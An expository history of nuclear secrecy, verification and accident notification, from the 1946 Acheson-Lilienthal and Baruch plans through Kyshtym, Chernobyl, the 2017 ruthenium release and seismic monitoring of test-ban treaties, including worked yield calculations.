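In January 1946 the American secretary of state appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control of atomic energy, and the committee appointed five consultants led by David Lilienthal. The consultants began by trying to design a system of inspection, but concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspection alone would fail.

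Producing material for a power station is largely the same work as producing it for a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge what the owners intended to do with the material. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. Able scientists would not want such a dreary job. Above all, the inspectors would fall behind, since nobody can look for a process they have never heard of, especially when its inventors are hiding it.

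Barnard and colleagues proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine and running small research reactors. Developing the technology would attract good people to the Authority and ensure that they knew at least as much as anyone trying to cheat.

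The arrangement would also make cheating much easier to recognise. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, a new mine would not prove cheating, but if only the Authority could mine it, any other mine would be a violation regardless of its stated purpose. In case the plan failed, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none could gain too much by seizing those on its territory.

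This was a clever way to reduce how much inspectors had to see, but it would not have removed the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors learn other secrets along the way. The Authority would have had to survey the whole world for uranium and station foreign staff at important industrial sites. A government that treated its maps and factories as military secrets would have had to give up much of that secrecy.

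The United States would release its secrets in stages, beginning with what other governments needed to judge the plan and ending with how to build a bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first stage might save up to a year for a country capable of building a bomb within five years. The committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could build one that quickly, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb three and a half years later.

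### The Baruch Plan

Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the American proposal to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international Authority but put punishment at "the very heart" of the system. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape penalties for breaking the agreement. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working. It would share enough information for others to understand the proposal, and more once they had ratified the treaty.

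The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a New Zealand newspaper report, shows that he agreed with Bohr that knowledge of atomic energy would inevitably spread, so countries should organise its exchange. He proposed a committee to do this. According to a cable from the Australian delegation to the United Nations, the exchange would include industrial production methods and the location of raw materials, which would have given the Soviet Union much of what it lacked. In July, the N.Z. Press Association reported, he told the commission's control committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

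The Soviet position then softened, at least in public. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's archive in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Shortly before, a scientific adviser had warned that the delegation appeared to oppose all verification. Stalin approved the change. But the new bodies would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Baruch had ruled out such a veto. At the end of 1946, the commission adopted a report containing his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

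Each side wanted the other to take the big risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with little more than a promise that nobody was secretly building more. Disclosure in stages was supposed to ease this problem, but the Americans set the stages and left their most valuable secret until last.

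### Secret from creation

In the summer of 1946, when negotiations had barely begun, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act*, which turned wartime secrecy into permanent law. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power. In most fields, information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private scientist with no government connection, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Disclosing it with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty.

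One of the Act's stated purposes was to share industrial information with other countries "as soon as effective and enforceable safeguards" existed. Acheson's committee had pointed out that other governments would need some of the secret information before they could judge a proposal for safeguards. Congress therefore made safeguards harder to negotiate by requiring them before information could be shared. The U.S. Code still forbids the exchange of restricted data until such safeguards exist, though it now allows exceptions.

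The rule applied to Britain too. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Roosevelt had promised full collaboration after the war in the Hyde Park agreement. But the agreement was so secret that most members of Congress who passed the Act had never heard of it. After Roosevelt's death, the responsible American officials did not have an authenticated copy. Churchill sent them a photograph of the British copy in 1945, with a note published as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

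Britain went ahead alone and tested a bomb in October 1952. The United States resumed full exchanges on weapon design only in 1958, under an amendment that required an ally to have made substantial progress of its own. By then Britain had spent years working out things that its closest ally already knew and had tested a hydrogen bomb, so it needed the help less than it had earlier.

### Whom the secrecy kept out

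On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States released an official history of its atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics and the main methods of producing uranium-235 and plutonium, but left out how to build the bomb and most of the engineering. It also set the limit on what scientists could safely discuss.

Soviet scientists had a Russian translation ready for publication by 10 November, according to a collection of essays from the Cold War International History Project (1994). Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had also given Soviet intelligence much better material, a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, and Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, used this description as the basis for their first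 bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

The Act cut off the British government, which had helped to build the bomb, after a member of the British team had given the design to Moscow. Some of the information it protected was hardly secret. Until 1950 the United States classified the average number of neutrons that a splitting uranium atom releases, 2.5, although physicists had published a figure of 2.3 before the war.

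Although the secrecy came too late to protect the wartime design, it covered later work and made things harder for countries without spies at Los Alamos. But lack of information was not the Soviet Union's main obstacle. Khariton stressed that using the stolen material still took an enormous amount of work, and the country also had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. This counts against the belief that the United States could keep its monopoly through secrecy.

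Soviet secrecy was more successful. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1950 as the earliest likely date for a Soviet bomb.

### The open world

Bohr had never been entirely happy with the Acheson-Lilienthal report, because he thought it paid too little attention to openness. After the United Nations talks failed, he began to see openness as a step that had to come before an agreement on atomic weapons, rather than as one part of it. In a 1948 memorandum for Secretary of State George Marshall, he suggested that the United States offer immediate openness to any country that would do the same. Each would have had access to information "of any kind desired" about conditions in the other, but Marshall did not make the offer.

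Bohr made his proposal public on 9 June 1950 in an open letter to the United Nations. By then the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, the United States had decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the Korean War was about to begin. He called for an "open world" in which everyone could learn about social conditions, technical projects and military preparations in every country. He argued that the offer would do good even if some governments refused it, because by refusing they would be admitting that their cause could not withstand scrutiny.

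Bohr recognised that openness would require bigger changes from some countries than from others. He treated this as a difficulty that other countries could help with, but it may have been a reason to refuse altogether. Stalin's government depended on controlling what its citizens knew, so an offer of free access to information about "all aspects of life" would have threatened it more than inspection of a few uranium plants. Widening the proposal made it more consistent with Bohr's principles but less likely to succeed.

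### Geneva, Harwell and fusion

Some barriers came down after Stalin died in 1953. In August 1955, about 1,400 delegates from 73 countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Soviet and Western scientists described their reactors and compared measurements they had made in secret. The numbers largely agreed, which showed that several governments had gone to great trouble to hide the same facts from one another. Oppenheimer called the conference "a modest thing, but a true beginning".

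The new openness also carried a risk. Delegates at Geneva published methods for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is a normal step in some civilian programmes but also one way to get material for a bomb. India later used one of these methods, Purex, to extract the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Help with its reactor and its own capable chemists also contributed, but the Geneva papers show why Barnard and colleagues had wanted to keep national governments from doing this kind of work.

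Openness went further in research on controlled fusion, the attempt to produce energy by joining light atoms. In April 1956 Kurchatov accompanied the Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin to Britain and lectured on Soviet fusion research at Harwell, the main British atomic research centre. Soviet scientists had passed powerful electric currents through gas and detected neutrons, which are a sign of fusion. But Kurchatov explained that these neutrons had not come from the hot, steady reaction that a power station would need. Many of his listeners were doing similar experiments but could not tell him because their work was secret.

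In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine at Harwell called ZETA had probably achieved fusion. They had to withdraw the claim in May because the neutrons they had taken as evidence of fusion came from another process, a possibility they had been warned about. Shortly before a second Geneva conference that September, the United States and Britain declassified almost all of their research on controlled fusion, and Soviet scientists published theirs.

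Governments could share fusion research because none of them had a valuable lead to lose. All three countries had found that hot gas escaped from their magnetic fields, and none was close to a working reactor. The research also had little to do with hydrogen bombs, which use a fission bomb to ignite their fuel. Officials had kept it secret partly because a fusion reactor's neutrons could make plutonium, but by 1958 the nuclear powers had easier ways to get it. By contrast, a country that knew more about weapons could build a better bomb within a few years, and publishing the design would have helped every other government that wanted a bomb.

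Sharing information worked well for fusion research. In 1969 British physicists took laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the remarkably high temperatures that Soviet scientists had reported in a machine called a tokamak. Laboratories around the world then adopted the design. But there is little sign that this cooperation made nuclear war less likely. The American nuclear arsenal more than doubled between 1955 and 1958.

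### Would Stalin have built the bomb anyway?

The usual reply to Bohr is that no approach could have stopped Stalin from building a bomb. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up having his own bomb. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that offered "any shred of hope" on this point.

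Gromyko's reason, however, was that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons. By 1946 that was a reasonable belief. Bohr wanted the conversation to happen in 1944, when nobody had a bomb to give up and the Soviet programme was still small. That programme became urgent only after Hiroshima. Gromyko's remark is therefore good evidence that the Baruch Plan would have failed whatever its details, but weaker evidence that an earlier approach would have failed too.

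Stalin eventually heard Bohr's view. In November 1945 Lavrentiy Beria, who ran both the secret police and the bomb project, sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky to Copenhagen with 22 questions for Bohr. Bohr told Danish, British and American intelligence about the visit, and his answers added little to the Smyth Report. He also told Terletsky that international control was the only defence against the bomb, and Beria passed this on to Stalin. It had no visible effect, but a private scientist's opinion three months after Hiroshima was a poor substitute for an offer from an American president.

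The more serious problem for Bohr's proposal is that the Soviet Union had much more to lose from openness than the United States did. The United States would have given up little, since Soviet spies had already obtained its most important secrets, and it would have learned about a Soviet programme whose progress it badly misjudged. The Soviet Union would have exposed its weakness after a devastating war in return for information it was largely getting anyway, so Stalin would probably have refused, or agreed and cheated.

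Bohr was right that the monopoly would be short, and probably right that approaching Stalin would do little harm. Soviet intelligence had been reporting on the project during the war, so its existence was not the secret Roosevelt and Churchill thought they would be giving away. Stalin mainly learned from their silence that his allies were hiding the project from him.

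## Nuclear accidents and the duty to notify after Chernobyl

The Soviet race to build a nuclear bomb produced large amounts of highly radioactive waste. On 29 September 1957 a tank of it exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the southern Urals. The Soviet government admitted this only in June 1989. By then a much larger accident at Chernobyl had led governments to sign a treaty requiring them to warn each other of nuclear accidents.

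### What Kyshtym could have taught

The tank's cooling system failed in 1956, and its design made repairs impossible. As Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995) describe in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, specialists at the plant wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without cooling. Over the next year the water evaporated and left an explosive mixture of nitrate and acetate salts, and a spark from a faulty instrument set it off. The explosion released about 20 million curies (an older unit of radioactivity). Nine-tenths of the radioactive material fell near the tank, and the wind carried the rest across the countryside.

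The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, the Soviet news agency Tass later said the government had kept the accident secret because the plant was military.

The United States also kept quiet about the 1957 Kyshtym accident. In May 1958, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) heard that Soviet staff and visitors at the Brussels world fair were talking about an accident, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* (1977). In 1977, after a request from a citizens' group, the agency released 14 documents on the subject and withheld 15. Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, argues that the CIA knew clearly what had happened by 1960, and that the documents stayed secret to protect the image of the young nuclear industry.

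*The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a secret CIA memo to the agency's director, supports only part of this. It advised against publishing an account of the accident and warned that the agency could get caught up in the American debate about nuclear waste. But it also called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event", so the CIA did not have a clear picture of the accident in 1978, even if it had one in 1960.

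Many Western experts made the same mistake. When the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the Kyshtym explosion in a British magazine in 1976, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called it "a figment of the imagination", according to Time's *A Mysterious Wasteland*. Medvedev then found more than 100 articles in Soviet journals about radioactivity in lakes, fields and forests, and showed that only a large accident could explain the contamination. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory checked the Soviet literature and agreed. But in the Los Alamos report *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, Soran and Stillman (1982) still blamed years of careless pollution instead of a waste accident.

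Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes a passage from the journal *Science* in which some of the sceptics reasoned that engineers understood the heat from nuclear waste well and could make the cooling "highly reliable". Engineers could do so, but Mayak had left a tank without cooling for a year. Secrecy also allowed people to exaggerate the harm. Medvedev wrote of hundreds of deaths, whereas a 2017 study attributed 27 of the 1,426 cancers in the exposed population to the accident.

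The operators of the American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, had the most to learn, since Hanford also kept waste in underground tanks. In the 1950s the plant treated some of this waste with ferrocyanide, which can explode if it gets hot enough in the presence of nitrates. A government laboratory warned in 1984 that an explosion equivalent to 36 tons of TNT was possible, though highly improbable. Its report did not become public until the summer of 1989. *Consequences of Explosion of Hanford's Single-Shell Tanks Are Understated* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that 22 tanks held significant amounts of ferrocyanide and that nobody knew enough about their contents to rule out an explosion. Each tank was 75 feet across, but its thermometers measured temperature only along a single vertical line.

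A prompt Soviet report might have persuaded Hanford to examine its tanks thirty years earlier, though it could not have stopped Hanford from adding the ferrocyanide, because most or all of it was already in the tanks by late 1957. The delay did little harm. *Resolution of the Hanford Site Ferrocyanide Safety Issue*, by Cash, Meacham and colleagues, reports that Hanford's engineers concluded in 1996, after six years of study, that the hazard no longer existed. But the engineers could not have known that beforehand, and had relied on luck for decades.

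### Sixty-seven hours in April 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The first official report to the Soviet leadership, described in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), wrongly said that the fire was out, the core was being cooled and evacuation was unnecessary. Times below are in Moscow time, two hours ahead of Sweden. Those for events in Sweden come mainly from a chronology by the nuclear archive Laka and from the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl – its impact on Sweden* (1986).

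| Moscow time | Hours since explosion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April, 01:23 | 0 | The reactor explodes |
| 27 April, 14:00 | 37 | Evacuation of the nearby city of Pripyat begins |
| 28 April, 09:00 | 56 | A check at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden finds radioactivity on a worker's shoes |
| 28 April, 12:00 | 59 | Forsmark's readings reach the Swedish radiation institute |
| 28 April, 15:00 | 62 | Swedish defence researchers name Chernobyl as one of five possible sources |
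| 28 April, 20:00 | 67 | Radio Moscow announces the accident |
| 14 May | 18 days | The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, speaks about it on television |

Forsmark's staff first suspected their own plant and evacuated about 700 people. But the reactor buildings were clean, and other Swedish plants were finding the same contamination. Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of air filters, built to check compliance with bans on nuclear tests. Less than an hour of analysis showed that the mixture of radioactive substances on the Stockholm filter could only have come from a reactor and, using weather records, that the air had arrived from the western Soviet Union.

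Swedish diplomats asked Moscow whether there had been an accident, and Moscow at first denied it. According to Swedes in the States, a Swedish-American news site, the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after Sweden warned that it would file an alert with the IAEA.

The Soviet record suggests that the expectation of being caught may have mattered as much as being caught. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, decided on 28 April to publish an announcement. Nobody mentions Sweden in the published excerpts of the meeting, the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986). Gorbachev said "we must not delay", and Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko suggested specially informing friendly countries that had bought Soviet reactors, but Gorbachev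 wanted to inform the Soviet public first.

### What the delay cost

Without a warning, Sweden lost about a day in responding. The cloud reached it on 27 April, so a warning on the 26th would have arrived in time, but Sweden detected the fallout before much harm was done. The main danger was iodine-131, which falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so precautions matter most in the first weeks. Swedish farmers kept cows indoors where contamination was above the limits, and even the high readings in dairy milk were only about a tenth of the permitted level. Poland, which also detected the fallout itself, began giving children protective iodine on 29 April and reached more than ten million.

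The delay did much more damage inside the Soviet Union. Most of Pripyat's some 45,000 residents spent a day and a half in the city after the explosion without knowing what to do. Vladimir Gubarev, a Soviet science journalist, told the party leadership that the radiation situation there had been clear within an hour, but that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow. Elsewhere, families kept drinking contaminated milk. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry account, cites a United Nations committee's figures of about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. Nobody can say exactly how many of these a prompt warning would have prevented, but avoiding fresh milk would have been a simple precaution.

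A faster Soviet announcement would not necessarily have been honest. By July 1986 the head of the Soviet investigation had told the Politburo that reactors of the Chernobyl type were "potentially dangerous" (Savranskaya 2020, *Top Secret Chernobyl*, vol. 2). In August, Soviet experts gave foreign colleagues in Vienna a long and unusually detailed account of the accident, but put most of the blame on the operators. The IAEA's advisers largely accepted this account and did not shift more of the blame to the reactor's design until their 1992 review.

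### The Convention on Early Notification

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl accident, and it came into force a month later.

Under Article 1, the duty to notify applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The article covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores, transport, medical and industrial sources, and power supplies in spacecraft. It makes no exception for military sites, so another explosion like the one at Kyshtym would be covered if it threatened a neighbouring state. But it sets no numerical threshold for significance, and the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether the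 release is significant.

Under Article 2, that state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It can do this directly or through the agency. It must then promptly send the details listed in Article 5, as far as it has them:

- the facility involved and the known or assumed cause
- the amount, make-up and height of the release
- the weather and the results of monitoring
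- protective measures outside the site, and how the release is likely to develop

The state has to explain the cause only if it is relevant to the spread of radioactive material across borders. A government could therefore meet its obligations without telling other operators of the same type of reactor what was wrong with it. It may also send information in confidence, and other states must then keep it confidential.

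Nuclear weapons are missing from Article 1. Article 3 says that states "may" report other nuclear accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared in 1986 that they would report accidents with weapons voluntarily. (The United States and the Soviet Union already had a separate agreement on such accidents, dating from 1971.)

The IAEA must pass notifications on to other states and give further details to those that ask (Article 4). A state that has had an accident must answer questions from affected countries as far as reasonably practicable (Article 6), and every party must name a contact point available at all hours (Article 7). The IAEA can help a country without nuclear activities plan a monitoring system if a neighbour with a nuclear programme has not joined (Article 8). Articles 9 and 10 allow other agreements, such as stricter pacts between neighbours.

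The treaty's enforcement is weak, with no provision for inspections or penalties. This made it easier for the Soviet Union, which had good reason to dislike inspections, to sign on the first day. Article 11 sends unresolved disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of both, as Uzbekistan did in 2025. A state can also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

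The convention now has 136 parties, made up of 132 states and four international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The parties include every country with a working nuclear power plant. North Korea, which makes plutonium for weapons in a reactor, has not joined.

### The event scale

The convention sets out when a government should warn its neighbours, but not how to explain an accident's severity to the public. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale for that purpose in 1990. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

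The tenfold steps are clearest for releases into the air. Officials convert the release into the amount of iodine-131 that would do similar harm, measured in terabecquerels (trillions of radioactive decays per second). A release equivalent to hundreds or a few thousand terabecquerels is level 5, one of thousands to tens of thousands is level 6, and anything much larger is level 7. Officials can also rate events by harm to people, damage inside a plant, or how many layers of protection failed, so a near miss can be rated even if nothing escapes.

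On the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, Kyshtym is at level 6. Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan are both at level 7, the highest, although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactivity. Final ratings also take time, because the country that had the accident assigns them and often lacks good data at first. Japan rated Fukushima at level 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 only after a month.

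### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began to detect ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. No government reported an accident, and none offered a cause when the IAEA asked its members whether they knew of one.

Scientists inferred details of the release without any admission. In a 2019 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Olivier Masson and colleagues pooled more than 1,300 measurements from Europe and beyond. The highest air concentration was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, in Romania. A damaged reactor would also have released iodine and caesium, but the filters held almost nothing except ruthenium, which suggested that the source was a plant that processes used fuel. The filters also held a trace of ruthenium-103, which decays about nine times as fast as ruthenium-106. From the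 ratio of the two, the researchers concluded that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier, an unusually short time before processing.

Researchers ran weather models backwards, traced the cloud to the southern Urals in late September, and estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels (nearly 7,000 curies), or about one three-hundredth of what the wind carried away from Kyshtym. The most likely source was Mayak, the plant behind the Kyshtym release almost exactly sixty years earlier. Mayak had an order from an Italian physics laboratory for a powerful cerium source, which required unusually fresh fuel, and it announced in December that it could not deliver. The failed order is consistent with an accident at Mayak but does not prove that one happened.

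Rosatom, the Russian state company that owns Mayak, denied any accident there. In November, Russia's weather service reported that ruthenium levels at Argayash, a settlement near Mayak, had been almost 1,000 times those of the previous month. A commission set up by Rosatom cleared the plant and suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere. France's radiation safety institute rejected this explanation because the IAEA had found no satellite containing ruthenium that fell to earth in that period.

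Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the convention, because it is hard to call the release significant for another state. A person who breathed the most contaminated Romanian air for a whole day would have received less than 0.3 microsieverts, about 4% of a normal day's dose from natural sources. The French institute thought that people might have needed protection within a few kilometres of the release, but the nearest border, with Kazakhstan, is more than 100 kilometres from Mayak. The best counterargument is that Article 1 also covers accidents that "may" have a significant effect on another state, and in the first hours the plant's managers could not have been sure how much had escaped or where it would go.

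The event scale counts a terabecquerel of ruthenium-106 as about six of iodine-131, which would put the release at around level 5, the same as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Russia has never rated the release because it denies that an accident took place. A release can therefore be one of the largest in decades and still fall below the threshold for notification if it happens far enough inside a large country.

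Independent detection makes denial much less useful, but it has limits. The measurements established what escaped, roughly how much, when and from which region. They could not show which equipment failed, whether anyone at the plant was hurt, or whether the managers have fixed the fault, which is what operators of other reprocessing plants would most want to know. The method also works only for substances that drift across borders and carry traces of their origin.

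### Near misses among operators

The engineers who run reactors share more information than their governments do, mostly in private. A 1977 incident shows why they might want to. That September, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they noticed in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged it to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached them. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made the same mistake, and much of the core melted.

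Since the early 1980s, regulators have sent accounts of such events to what is now the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, run by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency. Each report explains what happened, why, and what others should check. Only regulators and others in the industry can read the full reports, but the two agencies publish summaries.

Operators founded their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. Members send each other reports of faults and errors, and teams of staff from other plants visit each station to check for weaknesses, now about every four years. The teams report their findings to the plant's managers, not to the public.

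Confidentiality matters because newspapers, prosecutors and campaigns to close a plant can use a frank report of a mistake against its operator. Operators also have a strong reason to care about each other's mistakes, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book on the American industry. After Fukushima, Germany promptly closed eight reactors, although its government had learned of no new faults in them. Operators also give up little by sharing information, since a power station in Spain does not compete for customers with one in South Korea.

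Safety improved during this period. By WANO's figures, the rate of unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns fell by more than half between 1990 and the 2010s. But in the same years operators replaced old equipment, regulators tightened their rules, and owners found that reliable plants made more money. No one has been able to test whether the exchange itself improved safety by comparing plants inside it with plants outside it, because nearly every operator belongs.

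There is better evidence that sharing is not enough on its own. In December 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and knocked out some of its safety equipment. French operators strengthened their flood defences, and the industry abroad knew about the incident. But the owner of the Fukushima plant left its emergency generators and switchboards where water could reach them, and a tsunami flooded them in March 2011. WANO could not make the owner move them. It also keeps its reviews confidential, so people living near a plant cannot find out whether its owner has ignored a warning.

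## Rival scientists measuring nuclear tests and sharing weapon-safety technology

Air filters like those that traced the Chernobyl cloud are poor at detecting nuclear tests deep underground, because the rock traps most of the radioactive debris. Other countries have to rely on seismic waves, which travel thousands of kilometres through the Earth. They must work out from these waves whether the source was an explosion or an earthquake and, if a treaty limits the size of tests, how big the explosion was.

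### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards about equally in every direction, so it mostly produces compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces much stronger sideways "shear" waves. Seismologists often don't need to compare these waves to rule out a nuclear test. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that more than 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep to be a nuclear test or in an implausible place for one.

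Identifying nuclear tests gets harder as explosions get smaller, because small earthquakes and quarry blasts are common. A country could also try to hide a test by setting off its device during a large earthquake, but an explosion produces more high-frequency waves than a distant earthquake, and seismologists can filter out the lower frequencies. A more effective method is "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which can make the low-frequency signal 70 times smaller. The congressional study judged decoupling impractical above 10 kilotons (the Hiroshima bomb was about 13) but a real problem at one or two.

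### The Conference of Experts, 1958

In July 1958 scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to decide whether anyone could police a complete ban on nuclear tests. They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away, then raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres after other scientists protested.

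The Soviet delegation proposed about 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his plan, but they disagreed about how to handle events the system could not identify. The Western delegations wanted inspectors to visit every suspicious site, while the Soviet delegation wanted countries to be able to veto any visit.

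The agreement soon broke down. The United States carried out more underground tests that October and concluded from them that small explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought. When the scientists met again in late 1959, they split along national lines over the same data, as Barth describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. The Americans calculated that a one-kiloton explosion had a seismic magnitude of 3.65. The Soviet scientists left out readings they considered unreliable and got 4.2. Monitors would have to pick out such a test from 25,000 earthquakes a year of at least that size if the American figure was right, but from only about 3,000 if the Soviet figure was.

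National loyalty does not fully explain the dispute. The physicist Hans Bethe wanted a test ban but defended the theory of decoupling, one of the best arguments against a ban. Both sides also seem to have underestimated how easy a test in the Soviet Union would be to detect. Later formulas give a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada and 4.45 at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan.

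The Soviet delegation reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive, fired underground in Central Asia in 1960, had produced as strong a seismic signal as a five-kiloton nuclear explosion would in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist who had helped to develop the theory of decoupling, rejected the report because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, find the report understandable now that seismologists know how much the two regions differ. The United States could have learned about this difference early if the Soviet Union had published its measurements.

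In 1962 negotiators were still arguing about inspections. President Kennedy wanted at least five or six a year, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would allow two or three. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, even without the network planned in Geneva. They had learned to do so largely by studying nuclear explosions.

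### How a legal test looked like a violation

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. It was clear that foreign seismometers would detect an explosion of that size, but not whether they could measure its yield.

Seismologists first turn the ground motion recorded at many stations into a magnitude, m, and then use a formula based on explosions of known size to convert it into a yield in kilotons, Y. Khalturin and colleagues give these published formulas for well-buried explosions in hard rock (the logarithms are to base 10):

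Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

The formulas differ because the rock deep under Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy. The old, cold rock under Semipalatinsk transmits it well.

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a 150-kiloton device, the largest allowed, at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082. An American analyst who has only the Nevada formula calculates log Y = (6.082 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.669, or a yield of about 467 kilotons, more than three times the legal limit.

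The analyst can fix this by subtracting a correction from the magnitude before using the Nevada formula. A 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada would have a magnitude of 5.683, so the right correction in this case is 0.40. Half the correction is not enough:

| Correction | Apparent yield of the 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 265 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |

American officials had good reason to know about the problem. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. But when the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific advisers agreed that the formula needed correcting, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid missing a violation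 (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). The Reagan administration later repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

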